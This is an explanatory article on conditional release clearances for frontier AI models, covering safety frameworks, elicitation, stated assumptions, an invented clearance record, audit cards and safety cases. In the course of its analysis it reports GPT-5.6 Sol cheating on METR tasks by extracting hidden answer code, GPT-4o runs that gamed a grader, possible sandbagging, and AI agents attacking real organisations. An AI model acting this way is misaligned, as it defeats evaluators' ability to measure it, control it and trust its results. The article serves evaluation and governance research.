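# Conditional release clearance for frontier AI models: stated assumptions and re-testing after changes

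## What a release clearance covers

A release clearance is a decision by a developer or public authority to give a stated group of users access to an AI model. Clearance matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, because a model that can find faults in software or explain laboratory methods can also help someone break into a network or make a weapon. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that links the results of dangerous-capability tests to protections and the release decision. Those tests examine one version of a model in one setting over a few days or weeks, but people then use the model for months, sometimes in altered form and often with new software around it. A clearance therefore depends on conditions, which are the facts about the model, its safeguards and access to it that must stay true for the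 test results to remain valid.

### The model and the system around it

A language model consists of weights, a very large file of numbers set during training that turn input text into output text. Users rarely interact with the weights alone, because developers add input and output filters, documents to look things up in, memory of earlier sessions, and tools. The Singapore AI Safety Institute, in *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), likens the model to an engine and the system to the complete product. The same defect has different effects depending on what developers have added. A bare model may invent a historical fact, a customer-service chatbot on the same weights may invent a refund policy, and an agent with access to payments may pay out the wrong refund.

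The weights come in many versions. During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one point in the run, and a test on an early checkpoint may miss what later training adds. Outside evaluators increasingly want access to checkpoints, and OpenAI has agreed to give it to four of them, as ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on chosen data, changes the weights and therefore the behaviour, whether the purpose is to teach the model legal drafting or to remove its reluctance to help with a crime. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that even the same model may have materially different abilities when served by two providers, for instance because one stores the weights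 at lower precision or accepts shorter inputs.

A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools, memory, repeated attempts or other agents to work with. In an agentic system, a model runs in a loop where it selects an action, receives the result and selects the next action. Such a system can carry out a task over many steps with little human direction.

Safeguards limit harmful use. Some are built into the model's weights by training it to refuse certain requests. Others operate outside the weights, including classifiers (small models that screen questions and answers), account checks and human monitoring. Fine-tuning can undo refusal training, but it cannot directly alter a classifier on the developer's server.

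### From threat to decision

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes four steps in the usual evaluation of an existing model: listing the ways the system could cause harm, designing test tasks that stand in for those harms, trying to get the model to do the tasks, and holding back the release if the model succeeds. OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), gives more detail. In May 2026, *OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) still called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of the company's approach. OpenAI was rewriting it by August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), so the steps below follow the April 2025 version.

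**Threat.** Evaluators begin with a harm and a person or system that could cause it. OpenAI restricts its framework to severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The framework tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI sets capability thresholds for each area, which are levels of dangerous ability at which it requires stronger protections. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology when it gives people with only basic training meaningful help towards a known biological or chemical weapon, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. "High" in cybersecurity means, among other things, that the model automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. The higher "Critical" thresholds concern unprecedented threats, and OpenAI requires safeguards at that level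 during development as well.

**Test task.** Evaluators cannot carry out the real crime as an experiment, so they test models on proxy tasks. OpenAI's biological tests cover five stages, from the idea to the release of an agent, and include questions such as how to fix a failing laboratory procedure. A low score on a proxy is reassuring only if the dangerous ability requires the proxy ability. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model can fail the test and still be dangerous if there is another route to the harm.

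**Elicitation** is the effort to bring out the most that a model can do. A model that refuses a question or misreads a clumsy prompt scores zero on it, but that zero doesn't measure its ability. OpenAI therefore tests at the highest settings, with a variant of the model that hardly ever refuses and the best scaffolds available, and it adds fine-tuning if it plans to release the weights. However, an evaluator who tunes prompts on the questions used for the final score will get an inflated result. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using a handful of questions for exploration, roughly 70 to 80% for tuning the prompts, and the remaining 20 to 30%, kept unseen during tuning, for the reported result.

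Capability thresholds are written in words, so a developer has to decide which test scores count as evidence that a model has crossed one. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds", scores fixed in advance that suggest a model may have crossed the line. If the automated tests leave doubt, it can order "deep dives" such as laboratory studies or expert attempts to misuse the model. Test scores also need an error range. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, ISED, the Canadian government's industry department, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval from 74 to 89. If a developer had set its indicative threshold at 85, the score alone would put the model below it, but the result would be inconclusive because the interval includes values on both sides of 85.

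**Decision.** At OpenAI, test results go to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for more research. If the model has crossed one, staff also describe the planned safeguards and the evidence that they work, and the group may recommend release, further tests, or release on different terms. The company's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

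When evaluators cannot get a model to do the test tasks, they infer that it lacks the dangerous ability and is therefore safe to release. Barnett and Thiergart, who want developers to declare and defend such assumptions, call this one implicit. OpenAI acknowledges part of the problem by treating any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in use, since prompts and scaffolds keep improving after the test.

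### The clearance as a conditional statement

All of this fits into one sentence:

> If the developer offers version M to users U, with access A, under safeguards S and in scaffold T, then the risk from threats H stays below the threshold until date D.

In symbols, with R for risk, t for time and θ for the highest risk that the decision-maker accepts:

> (M, U, A, S, T) ⇒ R(H, t) < θ for every t up to D

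The five fields on the left describe the release, and the tested configuration (the exact version, settings, tools and safeguards used in the evaluation) has to match them or be more permissive. H and D limit the conclusion. A test of whether the model helps with weapons doesn't support a claim about fraud, and a test from March is weaker evidence by December, even if the developer has changed nothing, because outsiders have had nine more months to learn what the model can do.

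The threshold θ in this sentence is a level of risk, not a capability threshold. A model that crosses a capability threshold can still be released if safeguards reduce the risk enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's rule from before its 2026 rewrite, which let the company deploy a model if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the existing capability thresholds, or if they had passed a threshold and the required safeguards were in place. A clearance based on low ability depends on M, A and T, which determine how much anyone can get out of the model, and very little on S. A clearance based on safeguards depends heavily on S and U.

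A clearance is conditional, so a change to one of the fields can leave the release without support from the old evidence, even if it is still safe. Some changes are still covered. If evaluators tested a model with every safeguard off and found it incapable, that result also covers a version with an added filter. This argument works only where one configuration is plainly stricter than the other. A scaffold with fewer tools and a longer running time is neither stricter nor looser than its predecessor, so someone has to test it.

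A finding that a model is dangerous also depends on conditions. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that "with the right tools and access" it can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Tools and access are the fields T and A. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, applies similar conditions to judgments about protection. Reviewers ask at each stage, from research to public release, whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access.

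The full argument for such a conditional, with its evidence, is called a safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes safety cases as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk" and presents them as a goal OpenAI is still working towards for AI. A clearance record can be much shorter, since it needs only the seven fields and a pointer from each to whatever supports it.

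### An invented clearance record

The following example is invented, including the company, the model and every number. Orrin Labs wants to release a model named Tamarin-2 on 1 March. Orrin's evaluators gave a low-refusal variant of the model 120 hacking tasks, and it solved 37, or 31%, with a 95% interval from about 23% to 39%. Orrin had set its indicative threshold for hacking at 50%. In biology the variant scored 78% against an indicative threshold of 60%, and Orrin accepted that Tamarin-2 had crossed that threshold.

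| Field | Entry in the record | Support |
|---|---|---|
| M: version | Tamarin-2, final checkpoint, full precision, on Orrin's own servers | Both ability tests used a low-refusal variant of this checkpoint |
| U: users | Adults with a verified identity, one account each | Account checks; a trial with forged documents |
| A: access | Orrin's chat application only; no fine-tuning, no download of weights | Product settings |
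| S: safeguards | Refusal training; a biology classifier with its cut-off at 0.3; suspension after three blocked requests | The classifier blocked 1,164 of 1,200 harmful test requests (97%; Orrin requires 95%) |
| T: scaffold | Web search and a code tool; one agent; at most 50 steps per task | The hacking test used the same tools and the same limit |
| H: threats | Help for novices towards a known biological weapon; automated attacks on hardened networks | Orrin's threat analysis |
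| D: date | 31 August | A judgement about how fast elicitation improves; no test supports it |

The record contains two kinds of clearance. Tamarin-2 is cleared for hacking because it is not capable enough, with a safety margin (the gap between the test result and the threshold) of 19 points, or 11 measured from the top of the interval. It is cleared for biology only because of the classifier and the account checks. Field T is meaningful here because Orrin controls the only means of access to the model. If Orrin had sold programmatic access, customers could have written their own scaffolds, and the hacking test would have needed the best scaffold anyone was likely to build.

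Now take three later changes, each on its own.

*Orrin opens a fine-tuning service.* Field A stops holding on the day the service opens, and field M stops holding when the first customer trains a copy, because that customer is running weights that nobody has tested. The hacking score is the result most affected. It was measured on the original weights, and a customer could train a copy on thousands of solved hacking exercises. The gain might stay within the 11 points, but to find out, Orrin has to fine-tune the model as an attacker would and repeat the 120 tasks. Any test of the refusal training is in doubt for the same reason. The classifier runs outside the weights, so its result still partly holds, although Orrin should check that it screens the answers of retrained copies as well as it screened the original's. Orrin doesn't need to repeat the biology test to show that the model is over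 the "High" line, but fine-tuning may have brought a higher line within reach.

*Orrin builds an agent product on the same weights.* The new product runs for up to 2,000 steps, operates a web browser and starts copies of itself to share the work. T has changed completely but M has not, so anyone who tracks only version names would miss the change. The 31% came from a single agent with 50 steps, so Orrin must run the hacking tasks again in the new scaffold. The classifier's 97% is also doubtful, because the test requests were single questions, while an agent can spread a project over hundreds of small actions that each look harmless. H must also be reviewed, because the Singapore AI Safety Institute lists erroneous or unauthorised actions and privilege escalation among the risks that agentic systems add. Orrin's record never covered those risks, so they need new tests and a new entry.

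*Orrin loosens the classifier.* Biology students have complained about blocked homework, so an engineer raises the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.6. This is the smallest engineering change of the three, a single number in a settings file, but it breaks field S. The hacking result stands because the evaluators obtained it without a classifier. The biology clearance has lost its main support until someone reruns the 1,200 requests. Suppose the classifier now blocks 90% of harmful requests, down from 97%. An attacker with one account can keep trying until the third block, so the chance that at least one harmful request gets through rises from 1 − 0.97³, or about 9%, to 1 − 0.90³, or about 27%. (This assumes that the classifier's misses are independent, which understates the risk if an attacker can learn from each refusal.) Someone who can open twenty accounts gets twenty such chances, so the biology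 clearance also depends on field U.

Some people hold that developers must state and justify every assumption behind a release clearance, others that developers should clear their own models under their own frameworks, and a third group that public authorities should set the conditions. They disagree about whether fine-tuning or open weights (weights that anyone can download) void a test result, whether new scaffolds and agentic systems require a new test, how far a clearance can rest on safeguards, and whether release is the right time to test.

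## The view that every assumption must be stated and justified

Clearing a model because tests revealed no danger relies on assumptions that the tests don't establish, for instance that they covered the right threats and that the evaluators tried hard enough. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want regulation to require developers to list these assumptions, justify them and submit the justification to outside experts. If the justification is inadequate, they want development to stop.

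Nobody can check an unstated premise, and nobody notices when it stops being true. Suppose Orrin Labs, the invented company in the clearance record above, had written only "passed the hacking evaluation" and left out the one line needed to state the 50-step limit. The engineers who later built the 2,000-step agent would have had no reason to reopen the file.

The same reasoning rules out clearing a model as safe in general. Calling a model "safe" without conditions means that nobody can use it to cause serious harm, with any tools, at any later date. That is a claim about the upper limit of the model's abilities. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests establish only lower limits, and OpenAI concedes this about any single round of elicitation. When a model fails a test, it may lack the ability or the evaluators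 may have used the wrong method, and there is no principled way to tell which. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of the memory flaws in one benchmark, then 71% on a single attempt after other researchers gave it a better scaffold. A developer can therefore clear a model for stated users, tools and threats, but has no evidence for a wider clearance.

### Three assumptions about a model that already exists

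Barnett and Thiergart find three assumptions in any argument that an existing model is safe because it failed tests for dangerous capabilities. They judge each assumption separately for misuse, where a person uses the model to do harm, and for autonomy, where the model acts in ways nobody intended.

Complete threat modelling requires evaluators to have considered every route by which the system could cause harm. For misuse, they must find every route that a malicious person would find. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators might manage that with help from specialists, although a hostile state would be hard to match. They see much less hope for an autonomous system, because it may notice a route that no human has thought of. Listing "we have considered all relevant threats" as an assumption doesn't solve this problem, because neither the developer nor the reviewer can inspect threats that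 both have missed.

The argument assumes **valid test tasks**, meaning that any model with the dangerous ability could also pass the proxy test. Only then does being unable to pass show that a model lacks the dangerous ability. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, are unusual in stating this premise openly. They tested whether AI agents could acquire money and computing power, copy themselves to new machines and adapt to obstacles. Their 12 tasks ranged from finding a password on a computer to running a phishing attack against a consenting student, and they chose tasks they believed were easier than surviving in the wild. They were "fairly confident" that an agent capable of surviving in the wild would solve most or all of the 12. Experts can challenge or defend a premise stated this way. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators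 could justify such a premise for misuse if they understood the threat as well as the attackers do. But Barnett and Thiergart don't know how anyone could justify it for autonomous systems, since a machine may succeed by a method that doesn't require the skills tested.

For misuse, elicitation is adequate if evaluators get more out of the model than attackers will. Developers can arrange this by giving evaluators more access than the public. Evaluators receive a version without safety training and may fine-tune it, while the public uses the model through a monitored service. Barnett and Thiergart point out that attackers with stolen or openly published weights are on roughly the same footing as the evaluators, and that experts believe determined states could steal frontier weights now. An argument based on test scores therefore also has to assume that nobody has taken the weights.

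For risks from autonomy, evaluators need to do more than draw out a model's abilities better than human attackers could, because the model may be better at using those abilities than people are at eliciting them. Evaluators would have to get close to the model's true limit, even though it might underperform on purpose (sandbagging). Fine-tuning can sometimes force a model to show a skill, but only where people can supply examples, which they can't do for a class of software flaw that no human has discovered. Placing a model in a situation where it could misbehave unobserved can prove there is a problem, but it has a similar weakness, because a model that behaves well may only have recognised the test.

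Misuse gets a more favorable assessment on all three counts because it can be measured against what a human attacker could think of or achieve. That assessment holds only "in principle", and Barnett and Thiergart consider it extremely likely that current evaluations miss important threats or fail to elicit models' capabilities.

### Seven assumptions about models that do not exist yet

Developers also use tests to decide whether they may train a stronger model. They look for precursor capabilities, weaker skills they expect to see before a dangerous one, and plan to pause if those appear. Barnett and Thiergart count seven assumptions behind this practice.

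| Assumption | Can developers justify it? |
|---|---|
| Evaluators have covered every threat relevant to the next models | For misuse perhaps, though not yet; for autonomy no |
| The test tasks measure the precursor skills well | As for existing models |
| The dangerous ability cannot arise without the precursors | Not rigorously at present |
| Elicitation of the precursor skills is adequate | As for existing models |
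| The gap between precursor and danger is wide enough to catch | No; nobody can predict its size, or that it exists |
| Evaluators track everything that raises ability, including data, architecture and algorithms | Possibly, if developers must report honestly |
| Forecasts based on these inputs are accurate | Only with a track record, which nobody has |

Suppose a developer measures progress in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms, and tests at 10, 20 and 40 units. If a precursor skill appears at 12 units and the dangerous ability at 30, the test at 20 finds the precursor and the developer has 10 units in which to act. If the dangerous ability instead appears at 18, the test at 10 finds nothing, and the ability already exists by the test at 20. If both appear at 12 because one underlying improvement produced them, even constant testing gives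 no warning.

Kinniment and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about their own results. The agents they built in 2023 solved only the easiest tasks, and the team judged them far from able to replicate on their own. But the team would not extend that judgement to the next generation of models, for example those with 100 times the effective compute, unless someone tested those models during training.

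Based on these verdicts, Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulation stop development, and certain deployments, in two circumstances. The first is when tests show a sufficiently high probability that a system is dangerous, or that its successors will be dangerous before adequate security is ready. The second is when the developer supplies no list of assumptions, or reviewers find the justifications inadequate. For high-risk systems, they would let development continue only if the assumptions hold "with very high probability". They aim the rule at development because someone could steal an unreleased model, and a misaligned one could do damage during training or internal use.

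### What a hundred failed attempts can prove

Even where every assumption holds, a run of failures leaves some probability of success. In OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the model scored 0% on tasks of autonomous replication across 100 trials. Let p be the model's true chance of success on one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance that all 100 fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 100 times. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which so clean a run would happen only one time in 20:

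> (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295

A success rate of about 3% is therefore still compatible with 100 failures in a row. After n straight failures, the upper limit on the success rate is roughly 3 divided by n. Whether 3% is low depends on how often someone can try. At that rate, a person has an even chance of at least one success after 23 attempts and a 95% chance after 100. To bring the limit down to one in a thousand, evaluators would need about 3,000 failures in a row.

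The calculation also assumes that each trial adds new information. The GPT-4o tasks included setting up an open-source language model on a cloud account and building a relay for OpenAI's own service to support a fraud, along with several easier versions of these tasks. If 100 trials consisted of ten tasks run ten times each, and every run of a task ended the same way, the evaluators would have ten observations instead of 100, and the upper limit would rise to 26%. With a single attempt, the limit would be 95%.

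The 0% score depended on human judgement. A few GPT-4o runs passed the automatic grader, but evaluators reversed those passes after reading what the model had done. In one, it had started a web server of the right form without running the required language model behind it. The score also does not reflect the individual steps, such as logging into a remote machine, that the model completed in most runs.

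The last restriction is that the 3% describes only the conditions the evaluators sampled. As Barnett and Thiergart put it, a model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on further questions from that set, but real attacks don't come from a standard set. Changing the prompt, tools or time limit creates a different population of attempts, with its own unknown p. More trials narrow the interval for the tested configuration but provide no information about other configurations.

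### Evaluators on the limits of their own results

Evaluators have attached conditions of this kind to their findings since the first widely discussed tests of a frontier model. OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC) early access to GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. ARC's evaluation team later became the independent organisation METR. ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then tested whether this agent could make money, copy itself and avoid shutdown, and found it ineffective at these tasks.

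OpenAI reported in the system card within its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that ARC could not fine-tune the model for this work and never had the version that the public received. OpenAI added that the final version had a longer context (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and stronger problem-solving, which had been among the weaknesses holding back earlier versions. It said ARC would have to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning "before a reliable judgement" was possible, but it released GPT-4 anyway. Under Barnett and Thiergart's rule, OpenAI's statement that a reliable judgement required more testing would have been an admission that the elicitation assumption lacked a justification.

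When the team tested the released model later that year, it completed a few more tasks than the early version. Kinniment and colleagues offer this as a possible example of fine-tuning raising dangerous ability. The evidence is thin. They report 48 runs, one by each of four agents on each of 12 tasks, and the early model had a shorter context, so the extra successes may have had another cause. Still, the score did change when the team tested the released version that had been missing.

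By 2026 evaluators had better access but faced new difficulties. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails, and the model's raw written reasoning. METR set out to measure the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR calculates this by giving a model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had evaluated in the same scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

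METR's June 2026 report gives three results for the same model. If cheating attempts count as failures, which is METR's normal practice, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. If evaluators discard those attempts, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. If they count them as successes, it exceeds 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. One scoring decision therefore changes the estimate more than twentyfold, and METR calls none of the figures robust. An employer who wants work done as specified should count a cheat as a failure, while someone worried about hacking might count breaking into the test environment as a success because it is evidence of skill.

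*Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that an evaluation score is an inference that presupposes a theory of what it means to be capable at a task. Its experiments also showed that reported performance can depend strongly on the evaluator's modelling assumptions.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, citing other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI abilities. A reader who distrusts either source of evidence can give the conclusion less weight. METR also disclosed that it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR understood informally that they would check only for confidential material, and it changed no conclusion at their request,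 but OpenAI had the legal right to block findings that relied on private information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has refused to act as a certifier since its early months. techUK (2024), a trade association, reported in February that the institute did not intend its evaluations to label systems "safe" or "unsafe", and Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* described its first published results in similar terms. In October 2024, AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explained that the science was "too nascent" for outside evaluations to act as certification. The institute thought it was still far from being able to claim that its tests showed the most a motivated user could get out of a model.

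AISI applies the same caution to alarming results. During a cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI noted that the models were not commercially available in the configurations it had tested, and that it had no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. Developers have begun to include similar caveats. On 9 September 2026, six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

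### Audit cards and safety cases

METR's warning about oversight is in a footnote, and OpenAI's addition is in a change log. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, want such information in a fixed place. An audit card is a structured summary, either a separate document or a part of an existing report, in which evaluators give their justifications, assumptions and limitations under six headings:

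- who the auditors are, with their expertise and background;
- what they evaluated, and for what purpose;
- how they did it and how to interpret the scores;
- what access, computing power, time and money they had;
- who chose and paid them;
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can ask for corrections.

On such a card, METR's non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI's right of approval would appear in the body of the report.

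Staufer and colleagues compared what experts recommend with what evaluators publish. Of the 25 papers they reviewed, 23 made reporting assumptions a central argument. Of 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems from 2023 to early 2025, 12 stated any assumptions, and none received full marks for them. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average score was 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for the selection and payment of auditors. Staufer and colleagues devised both the template and the scores, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the gap between recommendation and practice is large. Outside evaluators scored higher than developers for justifications and review, but no higher for assumptions. METR's reports on OpenAI's o1 and on a Claude model scored zero for assumptions.

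An attacker might learn something from a published list of all the threats. Barnett and Thiergart would publish only what is safe to publish. ISED suggests a workable division in which the public gets general information, governments and trusted oversight bodies get sensitive detail, and the developer gets the full findings, including vulnerabilities.

The card's entry for obsolescence criteria is the part most relevant to a conditional clearance. It lists the events after which readers should no longer rely on the result. Staufer and colleagues give substantial fine-tuning, changed components and a new deployment context as examples. AISI's similar list of events that call for re-testing includes some outside the developer's control, such as someone else's release of a new agent framework or the discovery of a new way around safeguards.

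An audit card describes an evaluation, while a safety case argues for a conclusion, which AISI limits to "a particular training or deployment context". In November 2024 the institute published a template for one common part of such a case, the argument that a system is unable to carry out cyberattacks. A written argument of this sort can become outdated as easily as a test score. The remedy is to attach to each assumption something that staff can observe after release and a result that reopens the case. Some writers call this a dynamic safety case. For the invented Tamarin-2, part of it might look like this:

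| Assumption | What Orrin observes | What reopens the case |
|---|---|---|
| No available scaffold adds 11 points or more to the hacking score | New agent frameworks, tried each month on the 120 tasks | A gain of 5 points |
| Nobody outside Orrin holds the weights | Access logs and security alerts | Any suspected theft |
| The classifier blocks at least 95% of harmful biology requests | 200 new test requests each week | A weekly rate below 95% |

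The triggers need margins of error as much as the original tests do. If the classifier's true rate stays at 97%, a weekly sample of 200 will still fall below 95% about one week in 25 by chance. Orrin could order a second sample before it acts, but that would slow its response to a real decline. Some assumptions can fail without any observable sign. Orrin can watch for stolen weights and new scaffolds, but not for a threat its analysts never imagined or an ability the model has never shown.

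### Whether the rule amounts to a ban

The main objection to Barnett and Thiergart's proposal is that almost no developer could satisfy it, so it would work as a ban. Their own conclusions largely support this objection. They hold that nobody can currently justify an assumption that testing has fully elicited an autonomous system's abilities, or an assumption about the gap between a warning sign and a dangerous ability. They would also stop high-risk development wherever developers can't justify their assumptions, which means it would stop now.

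The standard looks even harder to meet when the assumptions are combined. Suppose a forecast rests on all seven assumptions, each is 95% likely to be true, and they are independent. The chance that all seven hold is 0.95⁷, or about 70%. To be 95% sure of the whole set, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each, and no evaluator has a record of predictions that could support such a figure. This calculation is rough, because the assumptions are probably positively correlated to some extent, which would raise the 70%. Also, a false assumption removes the support for a safety claim but does not necessarily make the model dangerous.

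For misuse, there is a good reply. A developer decides how much to claim, and a narrower claim needs fewer assumptions. If Orrin offers Tamarin-2 only in its own chat application, it doesn't have to predict every scaffold that strangers might build. Barnett and Thiergart describe conditions under which a misuse argument could succeed, with well-equipped evaluators and monitored public access. Present practice falls short, but developers know what would improve it. Barnett and Thiergart list some of these improvements, including auditors with the same access as the developer's own staff and much stronger protection for the weights. A rule that developers can meet by spending more and releasing less widely burdens them but falls well short of a prohibition.

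A regulator could also separate the duty to disclose from the duty to stop. It could require the list and the expert review, then allow a release with an acknowledged gap if other protections compensated for it. This would keep most of the benefit of stated assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart have reason to want more. They expect that once a test reveals danger, economic and political pressure will favour quick, incomplete fixes, and some people will argue that the science of evaluation is too young to justify a halt. They therefore want developers to commit in advance to red lines set well below the point of real danger.

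Disclosure without competent review could turn into form-filling. ISED warns that overly rigid reporting encourages gaming. Staufer and colleagues scored only how thoroughly evaluators reported, so a report could earn full marks on the review item by stating that it had not been reviewed and explaining why. Competent review also takes time. AISI estimates that a light round of automated tests takes one to two weeks, including checks and reporting, while expert attacks and studies with human participants can take several weeks.

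Barnett and Thiergart admit that they have no adequate answer to the question of how to make autonomous systems safe, and they accept a halt until someone can make a more principled case. Whether that is reasonable depends on how likely and how severe the harm from such systems would be, compared with what would be lost by waiting. People who agree that developers should state every premise can still disagree about whether the lack of a justification is a reason to stop, because they judge the danger differently.

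## The view that developers should clear their own models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each test models under a framework the company wrote itself, and its own staff decide whether to release them. They do not need outside experts to accept a list of assumptions first. The argument for this is that a developer knows its model better than anyone else, can test it at any point in training, and can change its methods faster than a legislature can change a rule. The argument holds even if developers are not impartial, as long as outsiders would do the job worse.

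### What developers know and how fast they can act

A developer has the training data, every checkpoint, the versions without refusals and the model's raw reasoning. Outside evaluators have only what the developer shares, and METR's verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol relied partly on scores supplied by OpenAI. This difference in access matters most for elicitation. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) planned to test copies of a model fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse, without safeguards. Only someone who can retrain the model can run such a test, though a developer may not run it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 revision, includes the charge that OpenAI ignored the fine-tuning part of its plan.

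Developers can also test before there is anything to release. In August 2026, preliminary results for OpenAI's unfinished model Astra were strong enough that the company could not rule out Astra reaching the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, which covered isolated test environments, limited network access and stronger protection for the weights. It planned to ask government agencies and independent organisations to evaluate the model before release. A regulator would probably have needed firmer evidence before ordering a developer to pause work.

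OpenAI went further that month, halting part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks and keeping its largest planned run on hold, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Amelia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that staff could not proceed until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that OpenAI also built monitoring meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. The company chose to take these costly steps, but it did so after its own agents had broken into another firm's systems.

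The best evidence for letting developers adapt is a mistake that OpenAI corrected. In 2023 OpenAI planned to check its safeguards by repeating the dangerous-capability tests on the protected model. But a protected model refuses direct questions, so a low score shows only that an attacker will have to find a way around the refusal. In 2025 OpenAI abandoned this approach as "flawed" and began to assess each safeguard separately. The critique, which faults OpenAI on most points, also calls the old method "totally inadequate". If a statute had prescribed the 2023 method, developers would have kept running a bad test until legislators amended the law.

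Release schedules have also shortened. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that advances in reasoning let the company improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. To keep up, OpenAI uses automated tests, and it still does deep dives to check those tests. An outside review that takes several weeks would be hard to fit between two such updates.

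### Who recommends and who decides

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. Leadership also appoints the group's members, who serve for one year, and its chair. The chief executive or a designee accepts any remaining risk and makes the final decision about release. Leadership may decide without the group, since OpenAI specifies that the group cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, but only the board itself can reverse a decision. The critique predicts that leadership will get what it wants, and that neither the group nor the board would successfully object. This prediction is sceptical but reasonable, given the appointment rules.

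The value of a self-administered clearance depends as heavily on who runs the tests as on who reads the results. Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, a Preparedness team designed the evaluations and sent a monthly report to the advisory group, the leadership and the board. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded this team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes the report and maintains that the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Outsiders cannot easily verify either account.

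*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a comparison of successive framework versions, quotes the October 2024 text of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. That version allowed the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer to approve interim measures when a model needed safeguards that the company could not yet provide. Until February 2026, the officer could also order a full assessment at any time. Such an officer still works for the company, but outsiders know whom to ask.

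Zhu found that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had replaced the three councils once named in its framework with an "appropriate governance function". A reader of the later wording cannot tell which body approves a model or who sits on it.

### What OpenAI counts as a covered system

Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has required testing of a new release or update only if it has "a plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold and no existing Safeguards Report addresses the risks at that threshold. A Safeguards Report describes the protections and the evidence that they work. A small model with no prospect of reaching the "High" threshold is therefore exempt. An update to a model that OpenAI already treats as "High" in biology might also be exempt, if the existing protections still suit it and it has no plausible chance of reaching "Critical".

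OpenAI gives four examples of covered deployments:

- every frontier model that it plans to release externally;
- any agentic system that substantially advances the frontier of ability, including significant agents that only OpenAI's own staff use;
- any significant change in an existing model's deployment conditions, such as enabling fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding major features, that makes an earlier report "no longer reasonably applicable";
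- incremental updates, and distilled models (smaller ones trained to imitate a larger one), whose abilities rise unexpectedly far.

This broad list is called good even in the critique. The definition concerns deployments, so the same weights can require a second clearance when OpenAI offers them in a new way. It also covers internal deployment, where a dangerous agent could do damage without a public release.

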